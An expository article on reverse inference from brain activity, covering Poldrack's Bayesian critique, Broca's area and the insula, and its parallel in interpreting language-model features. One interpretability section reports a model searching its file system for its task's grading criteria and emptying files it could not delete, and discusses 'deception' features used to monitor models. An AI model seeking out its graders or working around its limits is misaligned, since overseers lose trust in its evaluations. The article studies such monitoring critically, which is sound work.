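# Reverse inference from task-evoked activity in neuroscience and neural network interpretability

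## What reverse inference is, in brains and in neural networks

Reverse inference is reasoning from activity in part of a brain to the mental process behind it. For example, a researcher sees that a region is active while people do a task, recalls that it was also active in earlier studies of fear, and concludes that the task frightens them. Forward inference goes from a known mental process to the activity it produces. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (2025), an article on the law and ethics of brain recordings, illustrates the difference with anxiety. An experimenter who finds a pattern of activity in people who report anxiety is making a forward inference. Someone who later sees that pattern in a new person and concludes that the person is anxious is making a reverse inference, which is safe only if no other state produces the pattern.

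The psychologist Russell Poldrack gave reverse inference its best-known critique in 2006. People who study artificial neural networks now reason in a similar way. They look for inputs that activate part of a network, name the part after those inputs, and use that name to interpret the part's activity on new inputs. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that the two fields share a problem, since both must explain complex behaviour by the activity of very many small parts. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, go further and find the same gaps between observation and conclusion in both fields.

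### What it means for a brain region to be active

Much of the evidence in this debate comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen. When neurons become more active, they use more oxygen, and local blood flow normally rises by more than enough to replace it. The blood there then contains less deoxygenated haemoglobin, and the scanner detects that change in each voxel, a small cube of tissue. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025), 40 volunteers did a calculation task. In the regions that responded positively, the signal rose by only about 0.37%, while blood flow rose by 6.5% and oxygen use by 3.1%.

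A brain region is "active" only relative to a control condition. Researchers scan people in a target condition and in a control condition, then subtract the control signal from the target signal. The control may be a related task or rest, as *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* (2022) explains. So a region that is "active during reward" had a higher signal when people got a reward than in the control condition the researchers chose.

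The signal is also an indirect measure of neuronal firing. According to *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations* (2026), a review of fMRI methods, it tracks the energy a region uses for incoming signals and local processing more closely than the spikes the region sends out. Epp and colleagues measured oxygen use separately and found that it had changed in the opposite direction to the signal in about 40% of the voxels with a significant signal change. Signal decreases were harder to interpret than increases, because oxygen use rose significantly in four of the eight clusters where the signal rose but fell significantly in none of the nine where the signal fell. Calling a region active is therefore already a conclusion from indirect evidence. Poldrack accepts that conclusion and challenges the next one, that the activity shows a particular mental process was engaged.

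### Poldrack's schema

Psychologists have a good reason to want reverse inference. They usually study the mind through response times and error rates, and these cannot always settle which processes a task calls on. A scanner that could settle it would be a powerful new tool. But Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, found that the discussion sections of fMRI articles were full of arguments with this shape:

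1. In the present study, area Z was active in task comparison A.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when process X was (supposedly) at work.
3. So task comparison A engages process X.

One of Poldrack's examples concerns the striatum, a group of structures deep in the brain that researchers associate with reward. In a study using positron emission tomography, an imaging method based on radioactive tracers, people played an economic exchange game and could punish players who cheated. The dorsal striatum was active when the punishment was effective, and the experimenters inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding in itself. Another team scanned rats with fMRI, found more activity in the striatum while they suckled pups than while they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine. In Poldrack's account, both teams inferred reward only from activity in the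 striatum and the region's association with reward.

*Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)* (2019), a paper that compares language models with brain recordings, gives an example. A brain region is active when people count objects on a screen, and another experiment shows that the same region is active during internal speech. Concluding that people count by talking to themselves would be a reverse inference. The conclusion may well be true, but the region could take part in both activities for different reasons.

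The most public case is a New York Times article by the branding consultant Martin Lindstrom (2011), *You Love Your iPhone. Literally*. It describes an experiment in which eight men and eight women aged 18 to 25 heard or saw a ringing, vibrating iPhone while in a scanner. Lindstrom reported a "flurry of activation" in the insular cortex, which he described as associated with love and compassion, and concluded that the subjects loved their phones rather than being addicted to them. He also made a reverse inference that drew less notice, concluding that subjects "saw" the sound and "heard" the picture because their visual cortex was active when they only heard the phone and their auditory cortex was active when they only saw it.

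Within days, Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists replied in a letter to the Times (posted uncut in Poldrack 2011, *NYT Letter to the Editor*). They wrote that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain imaging studies, and that in studies of decision making it is associated with negative emotions more often than positive ones. Insula activity could reflect any of several processes. The Times had printed an opposite interpretation of the same region in a 2007 opinion article on voters' brains, which is quoted in Poldrack's slides *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*. That article cited increased insula activity as evidence that people who disliked the politician John Edwards felt disgust at his picture. Seventeen scientists wrote to the Times about it too. If insula activity can be interpreted as either disgust at a candidate or love of a phone, the choice between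 them comes from the interpreter's expectations, not from the scan.

As a deduction, the schema commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. From "if X is at work, Z is active" and "Z is active" it does not follow that X is at work, just as clouds do not prove rain, even though rain needs clouds. Poldrack notes that the argument would be valid if Z were active if and only if X was at work. Earlier studies were supposed to have shown the "if" half, and the "only if" half would make the argument valid by excluding every other cause of activity in Z. A standard imaging study cannot establish the "only if" half, because it only compares a task that involves X with a control. It can show that X goes with activity in Z, but it does not test the many other tasks that might also activate Z.

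A smaller weakness, indicated by the word "supposedly", is that the experimenters in the earlier studies chose a task and assumed it engaged process X, which they did not observe directly either.

Poldrack did not want to ban reverse inference, which he had used in his own papers. Scientists rarely have deductive laws to work with. One way they discover things is by reasoning from an observation to a plausible explanation, which the philosopher Charles Peirce called abduction. An inference that is invalid as a deduction can still provide evidence, but the iPhone article gave no indication of how strong its evidence was.

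### Neurons, attention heads and features

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. For each input, it computes a number for every unit, called an activation. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a new set of activations at each token. A neuron in such a model is a single unit, with one activation per token. An attention head is a larger component that, at each token, assigns weights to the tokens up to that point and carries information forward from those with high weights. When researchers describe what a head responds to, they usually mean the kind of token it weights highly. Hu and colleagues give the example of a group of heads that together identify the indirect object of a clause.

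Single neurons often respond to several unrelated kinds of input, which makes them awkward to label. Many researchers therefore work with features. A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, a particular combination of many units that they treat as one unit of representation. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. If $x$ is the list of activations at some token, the SAE approximates it as

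$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is, and $w_i$, $b$ and $c_i$ are other parameters the SAE learns. Training penalizes both the error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and feature activity, so most features are zero on any given token. A feature counts as active if it is above zero, and this definition includes no control condition.

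In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a mid-sized commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. They trained three SAEs on a middle layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. Unlike researchers using fMRI, the experimenter can read every activation exactly and run the same input again as often as needed. The features are less certain than the activations, because a different SAE can divide the same activity differently, as Hu and colleagues point out, and some of the activity is not captured by the features at all.

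After training, a feature has a number but no name. To name it, researchers run a large collection of text through the model, rank the passages by how strongly they activate the feature, and look for what the top ones have in common. Often another language model reads the passages and proposes the label. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 passages for each feature they discuss. The passages for one feature all mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Those for another concern transit infrastructure, and that feature also responds to ferries and even wormholes.

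A label can seem more accurate than it is when it is judged only by a feature's strongest activations. Strong activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are nearly all on references to the bridge, but Templeton and colleagues report that weaker ones include other monuments, similar bridges and nearby tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the feature's name because, most of the time when the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge.

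### Role inference and state inference

The phrase "what this component does" can blur two kinds of inference. Role inference means concluding what a component does from the tasks or prompts that activate it. State inference means concluding what process is happening now from a component's current activity.

Suppose a researcher reads the twenty passages that most activate a feature, finds people lying and hiding what they did in all of them, and uses role inference to label the feature "deception". Later, the feature is active while the model answers a customer's question, and a colleague concludes that the model is deceiving the customer. This second step, state inference, is the exact counterpart of what Poldrack criticised, with the label supplying the second premise of his schema.

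| | Striatum | Insula | "Deception" feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed now | Active when players effectively punish a cheat | Active when people hear or see an iPhone ring | Active while the model answers a customer |
| Taken from earlier work | Active in studies of reward | Active in studies of love and compassion | Strongly active on passages about lying |
| Conclusion | Punishing cheats is rewarding | The subjects love their phones | The model is deceiving the customer |

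A network researcher who ranks passages by a feature's activation starts with the activation and looks at what accompanies it. This is an advantage over neuroscientists, who typically start with a process and look for the region that becomes active, because inferring a state from an activation requires knowing what accompanies that activation. The inference would be valid if every activation of the feature, weak or strong, came with deception on every kind of input, but the twenty top-ranked passages from one collection of text do not establish that.

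Reverse inference has a further weakness in networks. The studies that linked the striatum to reward at least put people in situations meant to be rewarding for them, whereas the passages behind a "deception" label are mostly texts in which somebody else deceives somebody, and the model was only processing them. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that they called "treacherous turns". The passages they print for it include a company that changes its behaviour once a takeover is complete and a prosecutor who need not keep a promise after a confession. The label may describe those passages accurately even if the feature plays no part in treachery by the model. The same paper distinguishes knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying, and warns against reading much into the mere existence of such features. It also supports its labels partly with experiments in which the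 researchers forced features on and watched the output change, which is a different kind of evidence from activation.

Another of their experiments shows how far a careless state inference could go. They asked the model questions about itself, such as how it felt or what was going on in its head, and set aside the features that were also active for a question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for ghosts and souls, for being trapped, and for an artificial intelligence that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. Anyone who took these labels at face value would have concluded that the model was an imprisoned mind with dangerous plans. Templeton and colleagues suggest that a model might simply use a feature for harmful AI when it explains that its makers trained it to be harmless.

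Anthropic has already used features to infer a model's state. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a report on testing that model, describes a search through transcripts from the model's training. Staff chose SAE features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged a transcript when a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. They then discarded groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it, and examined the most worrying of the rest by hand. In one of the remaining transcripts, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for its task's grading criteria, which it eventually found.

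This is a sensible use of a weak inference, because people used the activation to decide where to look and the transcript to see what the model had done. Elsewhere, the same system card relies more heavily on a label. A fault in the training set-up had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it considered this. Anthropic describes the restriction as one that the model "internally represents as morally wrong". The transcript can confirm that the model emptied the files, but the claim about a moral judgement rests largely on the label.

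How strongly such an activation supports the inference depends on the contrast used to define the component as active, and on how often the component is active when the process is at work and when it is not (the likelihoods). It also depends on the base rates of the process and of the activation, and on the list of candidate functions from which someone chose the name. The insula is active in up to a third of imaging studies, and Lindstrom's readers needed to know this base rate to interpret the flurry of insula activity.

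## How strongly activation supports a process

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives how far activity in a brain region changes the probability of a mental process. Poldrack used it to measure the strength of the reverse inference from activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, to language use.

### The formula and its terms

Let $X$ mean that a task engages some process, and let $A$ mean that a region is active during the task. There are two ways to write the probability that both are true:

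$$P(X \text{ and } A) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) = P(A \mid X)\,P(X)$$

Dividing by $P(A)$ isolates $P(X \mid A)$, the quantity that someone making a reverse inference wants to know. The region may be active with the process or without it, so $P(A)$ is a sum of two parts. With $\bar{X}$ for the absence of the process, the result is the form Poldrack used:

$$P(X \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(A \mid X)\,P(X) + P(A \mid \bar{X})\,P(\bar{X})}$$

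In a scanner experiment the terms have these meanings:

- $P(X)$, the prior, is the probability that the task engages the process, before anyone looks at the scan.
- $P(A \mid X)$ is how often the region is active in tasks that engage the process. Forward inference supplies this number.
- $P(A \mid \bar{X})$ is how often the region is active in tasks that do not engage the process.
- $P(X \mid A)$, the posterior, is the probability of the process once the researcher has seen the activity.

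The second step of Poldrack's schema, that area Z was active in other studies of process X, concerns only $P(A \mid X)$. Going directly from this step to the conclusion ignores the other two inputs.

The denominator, $P(A)$, is the base rate of activation. Since $P(A \mid X)$ cannot exceed 1, the posterior cannot exceed $P(X)/P(A)$, which limits how strongly activity in an often-active region can support a process. If the insula is active in a third of all studies, activity there can at most triple the probability of a process. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that a ringing iPhone evokes love could raise that estimate to at most 30% after seeing Lindstrom's scans, and only if love activated the insula every time. Single points in the insula are active somewhat less often. In later lecture slides, Poldrack cites an analysis in which some of them were active in as many as 20% of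 studies, and he still calls activity there weakly selective.

Odds often make the calculation easier. The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Writing the theorem once for $X$ and once for $\bar{X}$, then dividing the first by the second, cancels $P(A)$:

$$\frac{P(X \mid A)}{P(\bar{X} \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid X)}{P(A \mid \bar{X})} \times \frac{P(X)}{P(\bar{X})}$$

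The left side is the posterior odds and the last fraction is the prior odds. The fraction between them is the Bayes factor, the amount by which the scan result multiplies the prior odds. If a region is active as often without the process as with it, the factor is 1 and the scan leaves the odds unchanged. The equation also applies to a network feature labelled "deception", where the number most likely to be missing is how often the feature is active while the model is not deceiving anyone.

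### Broca's area and language

Poldrack took his numbers from BrainMap, a database of published imaging results, which in September 2005 held 3,222 task comparisons from 749 papers. He centred a cube 20 mm wide on a point in the left inferior frontal gyrus where an earlier experiment had found activity for both the sounds and the meanings of words. He then counted how many of the comparisons that BrainMap classed as language had activity inside the cube, and how many of the others did. In *Understanding brain networks and brain organization*, Pessoa (2014) points out that this was, if anything, a favourable test for reverse inference, because Broca's area has long been linked with language.

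| | Language | Not language |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, or 0.191, and in 199 of 2,353 others, or 0.085. The Bayes factor is therefore

$$\frac{166/869}{199/2353} \approx 2.26$$

which Poldrack rounds to 2.3. From a prior of 0.5, which means even odds, the odds of language rise to 2.26 to 1. That is a probability of 2.26/3.26, or 0.69.

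Under a convention that Poldrack attributes to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, a Bayes factor of 1 to 3 is weak evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong. So activity in perhaps the most famous language region is weak evidence of language processing. Sampling error is unlikely to change this conclusion much. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the factor would be about 1.9 to 2.7. The true interval is probably somewhat wider, because many comparisons came from the same papers.

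The posterior depends heavily on the prior, as these results from the same counts show:

| Prior probability of language | After activity in the cube | After no activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The prior of 0.27 is the share of comparisons in BrainMap that involved language. With that prior, the posterior is the share of active comparisons that involved language, which is 166 of 365, or slightly less than half.

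Poldrack used a prior of 0.5 only as an illustration, and it is too high for many reverse inferences. Researchers usually use reverse inference for a process that their task does not directly manipulate, and Poldrack expects the prior to be relatively low in such cases. With a prior of 0.1, activity in the cube raises the probability of language processing to only 0.20. Even a Bayes factor of 10, the threshold for strong evidence, would raise it to only about 0.53.

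Inactivity in Broca's area is even weaker evidence than activity, and gives almost no reason to conclude that a task did not involve language. The cube was inactive in 81% of the language comparisons and 92% of the others, which gives a factor of about 0.88 and lowers a probability of 0.5 only to 0.47.

Consumer researchers have made the inference that Poldrack tested. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* (Cao and Reimann, 2020) reviewed more than 50 imaging studies from that field. In one, people judged unfamiliar brands, and the experimenters interpreted activity in Broca's area as linguistic processing. In another, on salespeople, the experimenters treated Broca's area as part of the mirror neuron system, which researchers associate with both performing actions and watching them. With a Bayes factor of about 2.3, the first team had only weak grounds for choosing language over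 alternatives such as the second team's interpretation.

### How large a region to use

Poldrack repeated the search with cubes of four sizes around the same point. The Bayes factor was 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide, 2.4 for 12 mm, 2.3 for 20 mm and 1.7 for 40 mm. Starting from even odds, activation in the smallest cube raises the probability of the process to 0.82, and activation in the largest raises it to 0.63. Only the smallest cube provides moderate evidence.

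Researchers often equate Broca's area with a fold called the pars triangularis. In one standard atlas, the fold has a volume of about 20,100 cubic millimetres, the same as a cube between 27 and 28 mm wide. If the trend across the four cubes holds, the factor for activity anywhere in that fold would be between 1.7 and 2.3. Estimates from smaller cubes may be less reliable, though. The cubes share a centre, so a smaller one cannot contain more activations than a larger one, and the figure of 4.5 is probably based on far fewer of them. Poldrack gives no margin of error for that figure.

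Later work on Broca's area suggests why the factor for the whole region is so low. In *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) scanned 40 people while they read sentences and lists of made-up words. One part of Broca's area responded more to the sentences and responded little to arithmetic, memory for locations and most of the other tasks. The parts around it responded more to the harder version of almost every task, whether or not it involved words. Each kind of tissue appeared in at least 90% of the participants. A 20 mm cube can easily include both, so activity inside it could come from mental effort or language.

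The language part was not perfectly selective either. Its portion in area 44, one of the two anatomical areas of Broca's area, also responded more to the harder versions of a verbal memory task and of the Stroop task, in which people must suppress a habitual response.

The position of these areas also varies from person to person, which blurs any region that researchers define on a standard brain. In *The Extended Language Network*, Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied 772 people who read sentences and made-up words, 489 of whom also did a demanding spatial memory task. They measured selectivity as the response to sentences minus the response to the hard version of the memory task. In the coarsest of three atlases, 11 of 72 regions were selective for language when the researchers averaged over each whole region. They then selected the 10% of voxels in each region that responded most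 to language in each person, and measured those voxels' responses in separate data. They found selective areas in 20 regions this way, and the whole-region averages had understated selectivity by a factor of two to three.

This measure compares the sizes of responses to two tasks, so it is not a Bayes factor. Wolna and colleagues caution that some of these areas may respond to music or other non-verbal material that the study did not test. But their result means a low Bayes factor for a named region can understate how selective the tissue inside it is. A researcher who locates the language area in each participant may be able to make a stronger inference than BrainMap's counts support.

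### Consistent responses and selective ones

A region responds consistently to a process if it is active nearly every time the process occurs, which means $P(A \mid X)$ is high. To be selective, it must also be mostly inactive when the process is absent. Suppose one region is active in 90% of tasks that involve fear and 75% of tasks that do not. Its Bayes factor is 1.2, so its activity is very weak evidence of fear. A second region that is active in only 20% of fear tasks but 1% of the others has a Bayes factor of 20. More experiments on fear would improve the estimate of $P(A \mid X)$ for both regions, but experiments without fear are needed to show how they differ in $P(A \mid \bar{X})$.

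The amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, is a common example. Jones, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2025) note in *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a guide to measuring brain activity with light sensors in a cap, that pictures of fearful faces reliably activate it. So do learning, surprise and attention. They advise researchers never to infer a person's cognitive state from brain activity alone. This is stricter than Bayes' theorem requires, because even weak evidence shifts the odds. Their caution makes more sense for the applications they have in mind. Engineers would like to use activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobe, to gauge how hard someone is working. Jones and colleagues would accept this, with caveats, if studies showed that activity followed workload across a wide range of tasks.

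The insula responds consistently to several processes, but little of it is selective for any one of them. Kwon, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent and selective representations of pain, appetitive processes, aversive processes*, combined scans of 540 people from 36 studies of pain, appetitive processes such as reward, unpleasant experiences other than pain, and cognitive control, which includes tasks such as holding items in memory. Average activity across the whole insula rose in all four domains, and most for pain. But only about 9% of the 6,012 voxels they examined were selective for one domain: 320 for pain, 142 for cognitive control, 75 for unpleasant experiences and 14 for appetitive processes. Another 120 were active in all four domains.

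Even those voxels are selective only among four domains, and only relative to the rest of the insula, because the researchers had first removed each person's overall level of insula activity. In new data, a task in which people anticipated winning money also activated the zone for cognitive control, probably because it demanded fast responses. Kwon and colleagues also used Bayes factors, but theirs compare the hypothesis that a domain activates a voxel with the hypothesis that it does not. A large factor for pain therefore strongly supports a forward inference, but it cannot be used as the factor in Poldrack's formula.

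### What Poldrack thought the numbers could not settle

Poldrack presented the Broca's area calculation as a proof of concept and thought its most important limit was the coarseness of BrainMap's categories. Under cognition, the database listed broad headings such as attention, language, memory, music and reasoning. It divided language into orthography, phonology, semantics, speech and syntax. Psychologists want to infer much more specific operations, and he thought powerful reverse inference would require a better list of mental processes. The factor of 2.3 was for language as a whole, and it could be much higher for one operation within language and near 1 for another.

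BrainMap also covered only part of the imaging literature, and Poldrack asked how the selection of studies might bias estimates of selectivity. If studies that found the expected activity in Broca's area were more likely to enter the database, for example, the estimate of $P(A \mid X)$ for language would be too high. The relevant prior is also the probability of the process given the particular task, a point that later defenders of reverse inference develop. BrainMap's 0.27 reflects which experiments researchers published and curators entered, so it is a poor guide to whether a given task, such as judging a brand, involves language.

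Poldrack saw two ways to strengthen a reverse inference, one of which is to raise the selectivity of the response. Experimenters cannot change how selective a region is, but they can estimate its selectivity from a database, choose a smaller region, or look for activity across a network of regions, which may be more specific to the process than any single region.

The other is to raise the prior, by choosing a task that is likely to engage the process or by collecting behavioural evidence for it. If the behavioural evidence has its own Bayes factor of 3, and if behaviour and brain activity are independent given whether the process is present, the two factors multiply. Combined with the factor for activity in Broca's area, the behavioural evidence would give a Bayes factor of 6.8, enough to raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.87. But the scan adds less when the prior is already high. In the last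 row of the table of priors, activity in Broca's area raises the probability of language only from 0.90 to 0.95, so nearly all the confidence comes from the choice of task.

### The case of moral judgment

Poldrack used a 2001 experiment by Joshua Greene and colleagues to show how behaviour can strengthen a reverse inference. Greene's team scanned people as they considered moral dilemmas. In "personal" dilemmas, the reader could save several lives by harming someone directly, such as by pushing a man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway train. In "impersonal" ones, the harm was more remote, such as pulling a lever to divert the train towards one worker instead of five. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate and the angular gyrus, which the team took as a sign of emotion. In these dilemmas, people also took longer to call the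 harmful act appropriate than to call it inappropriate, which suggested that they had to overcome an emotional reaction to approve of it.

Greene's team later developed these results into the dual-process account of moral judgment, in which a fast emotional process tends to forbid the harmful act and a slower reasoning process tends to favour saving more lives. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue that the brain imaging evidence for this account fails because it relies on reverse inference. Researchers now describe the supposed emotion regions as part of the default mode network, a set of regions that is often more active when people have no demanding task. More recent work has also found this network active while people hold information in memory, with activity that followed the amount of detail rather than the emotional tone. In Poldrack's formula,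 this means that $P(A \mid \bar{X})$, the probability of the activation when emotion is not engaged, is higher than the 2001 interpretation assumed.

Quinlan and Cohen report that later work also discredited the interpretation of the response times, the behavioural evidence that had been the reason for giving the inference a higher prior. They add that the 2001 scans compared kinds of dilemma, not kinds of answer, so they contained no evidence that approving the harmful act and rejecting it involved different regions. A follow-up by Greene's team did compare answers. It found that activity in a region the team had linked to emotion went with approving the act, the opposite of what the account would suggest. The team responded that reasoning still tended to favour approval, but that it would be too simple to tie one kind of judgment wholly to emotion and the other wholly to cognition.

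Quinlan and Cohen conclude that the foundational support from neuroscience "appears invalid". That conclusion is too strong for the claim that personal dilemmas engage emotion. The experimenters expected pushing a man to his death to be upsetting, as most people would, so the prior was high before the scan and a Bayes factor near 1 leaves it high. The claim that two separate processes compete to produce the judgment has weaker support. We would expect much the same activity from a single decision process that treats emotion as one of its inputs, so the scans give little reason to prefer two processes to one.

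## Defences of reverse inference

Defenders of reverse inference mostly accept Poldrack's formula. Some argue that critics have put the wrong probabilities into it, and others argue that researchers need only a weaker conclusion than the one critics attack. Several rely on experiments that critics also cite, including the scans of people considering moral dilemmas.

### Comparing two named hypotheses

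Poldrack's Bayes factor compares a process with its absence, which is an awkward thing to measure. A task that does not involve language may involve arithmetic, music, fear or something else, and each of these activates Broca's area at its own rate. If exactly one of the alternatives $Y_1, Y_2, \ldots$ is at work whenever $X$ is not, then

$$P(A \mid \bar{X}) = \sum_i P(A \mid Y_i)\,P(Y_i \mid \bar{X})$$

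The last term is a set of prior probabilities, so calculating the Bayes factor requires knowing how common every alternative is. Reaching a posterior then requires another prior, for $X$ itself.

In 2014 the philosopher Edouard Machery proposed doing without these priors. As Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, explain, Machery recast reverse inference in "likelihoodist" terms. Likelihoodists treat evidence as favouring one named hypothesis over another, and measure how strongly it does so with the ratio

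$$\frac{P(A \mid H_1)}{P(A \mid H_2)}$$

According to *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist*, this approach is attractive because it avoids prior probabilities, which arguably lack an objective justification in typical cases.

An experiment on the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, shows how such a comparison could work. In *There and Up Again*, a defence of reverse inference, Del Pinal and Nathan (2013) describe a well-known demonstration in which people who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while would-be buyers offered $2.87. The effect might arise because losing a possession is distressing, or because owning a thing makes it look better. Brian Knutson and colleagues scanned people who were buying and selling goods such as iPods and digital cameras. Earlier studies had linked the insula to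 distress, and the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, to finding a product attractive. When people looked at goods they could sell rather than goods they could buy, the right insula was more active, especially in people with a large endowment effect, but the nucleus accumbens was not.

Many tasks activate the insula, so its activity alone is poor evidence of distress. But it may still be good evidence of distress rather than attraction. Suppose, for illustration, that the insula is active in 60% of tasks that distress people and in 20% of tasks in which they merely find something more attractive. Insula activity then favours distress over attraction by 3 to 1, no matter how many other processes activate the insula.

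But both hypotheses may be improbable. Del Pinal and Nathan mention that people may instead want to avoid a bad deal, an explanation the experiment did not test. Suppose that this desire also activates the insula 60% of the time, and that before the scan it had a probability of 0.90, against 0.05 each for distress and attraction. After the scan, distress is three times as probable as attraction, but its probability is still only about 0.05. Judging how probable a hypothesis is therefore requires some estimate of the priors as well as the likelihood ratio. Lindstrom's article compared love with addiction, and even if the insula activity had favoured love, the iPhone users may have felt neither.

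A second difficulty arises when the two hypotheses are whole theories. Del Pinal and Nathan point out that a test needs only one component process that belongs to one theory and not its rival, provided researchers know where to look for it. In the moral dilemmas, that component is negative emotion. One theory is that the thought of pushing a man off a footbridge triggers an emotion that stops people from just counting the lives saved. The rival theory is that an abstract rule against using people as a means stops them. Del Pinal and Nathan argue that finding emotion must favour the emotional theory, which requires it, over the rule theory, which only permits it as a side effect.

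Del Pinal and Nathan are right that evidence of emotion favours the emotional theory, but it may do so only slightly. Suppose nearly everybody would find the thought of pushing the man upsetting whichever theory is true, with a probability of 0.9 under the rule theory. Then even knowing for certain that people felt emotion would favour the emotional theory by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1 to 1. Del Pinal and Nathan also have other evidence. Regions associated with applying rules were not more active in the footbridge dilemmas, and people were more willing to push the man after experimenters had put them in a good mood. The mood experiment is stronger evidence than the scan because the experimenters changed the emotion and observed what happened to the judgment.

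For a network feature labelled "deception", a likelihoodist would compare how often the feature is active when the model deceives someone with how often it is active when the model only reads about deception. Since the label came from passages in which other people lie, the ratio of these two frequencies could easily be close to 1.

### Counting only similar tasks

Hutzler and Del Pinal and Nathan keep the priors and instead restrict every probability to the task at hand. Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, proposed a version of Poldrack's formula with the task, $T$, added to every term. In odds form it is

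$$\frac{P(X \mid A, T)}{P(\bar{X} \mid A, T)} = \frac{P(A \mid X, T)}{P(A \mid \bar{X}, T)} \times \frac{P(X \mid T)}{P(\bar{X} \mid T)}$$

His example, which Del Pinal and Nathan retell, concerns the left fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain. Suppose this region is active both when people look up a word in memory and when they perceive a face. If they are looking at printed words, the faces are irrelevant, and studies of faces should not count against the inference. Invented counts show the effect:

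| Comparisons included | Active with word look-up | Active without it | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 60 of 100 | 135 of 300 | 1.3 |
| Tasks with printed words | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 6 |

Most of the 135 activations in the top row come from face tasks. Excluding those tasks reduces $P(A \mid \bar{X})$ from 0.45 to 0.10, so activity raises the probability of $X$ from 0.5 to 0.86 instead of to 0.57.

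The gain depends on having the comparisons in the bottom row, which require scans of people who saw printed words without looking them up in memory, perhaps because they were judging the colour of the letters. If the region were also active in those tasks, conditioning on the task would weaken the inference. Knowing the task also changes the prior. Most people who read a word look it up, so if $P(X \mid T)$ is already 0.95, a Bayes factor of 6 raises it only to 0.99.

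Del Pinal and Nathan apply the same idea to the amygdala, which they list among the regions more active in footbridge dilemmas than in dilemmas about pulling a lever. Critics object that the amygdala also responds to strong odours, sexually arousing stimuli, sharp contours and the trustworthiness of faces. But the two kinds of dilemma do not differ in these features, so the features cannot easily explain the difference in activity. Novelty is harder to exclude because, as the philosopher John Bickle suggested to them, people are rarely asked to use someone as an instrument. Del Pinal and Nathan reply that both dilemmas are unusual, and that experimenters could settle the matter by varying how novel the dilemmas are.

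This reasoning uses two tasks and two results, which do not fit Hutzler's formula. A researcher cannot condition on the amygdala being both active and inactive. Del Pinal and Nathan therefore pair each task with its result and ask for

$$P(X \mid \langle \text{footbridge}, A\rangle \text{ and } \langle \text{lever}, \bar{A}\rangle)$$

Some defenders of reverse inference admit that nobody can calculate a meaningful value for the amygdala. Their defence supports the view that the inference is stronger than critics suppose, but does not show how strong it is.

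They also use it to explain what went wrong in the swing-voter study behind the 2007 Times article. The experimenters interpreted amygdala activity during videos of Mitt Romney as anxiety or a similar emotion, but Romney might have been less familiar than the other candidates, or more attractive. Videos of famous and unknown people, some of them attractive, would have helped to separate these explanations.

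Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted Hutzler's analysis but thought the title of Hutzler's paper overstated it. He objected that researchers rarely have earlier data from the same task, and that they usually make reverse inferences in areas where they do not know what to expect. For instance, there was no set of comparable scans of people listening to a ringing iPhone, so Hutzler's formula could not have justified that inference.

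Del Pinal and Nathan need less data because they exclude alternatives by inspecting the tasks. But their reply to another objection makes Poldrack's objection harder to answer. Some critics call reverse inference circular because researchers assume that a task engages a process and then claim to discover that process in a similar task. Del Pinal and Nathan respond that researchers can link a region to fear using simple tasks that involve no moral decisions, such as showing people something frightening. However, the less those tasks resemble moral dilemmas, the less researchers can learn from them about how often fear activates the region during a moral dilemma.

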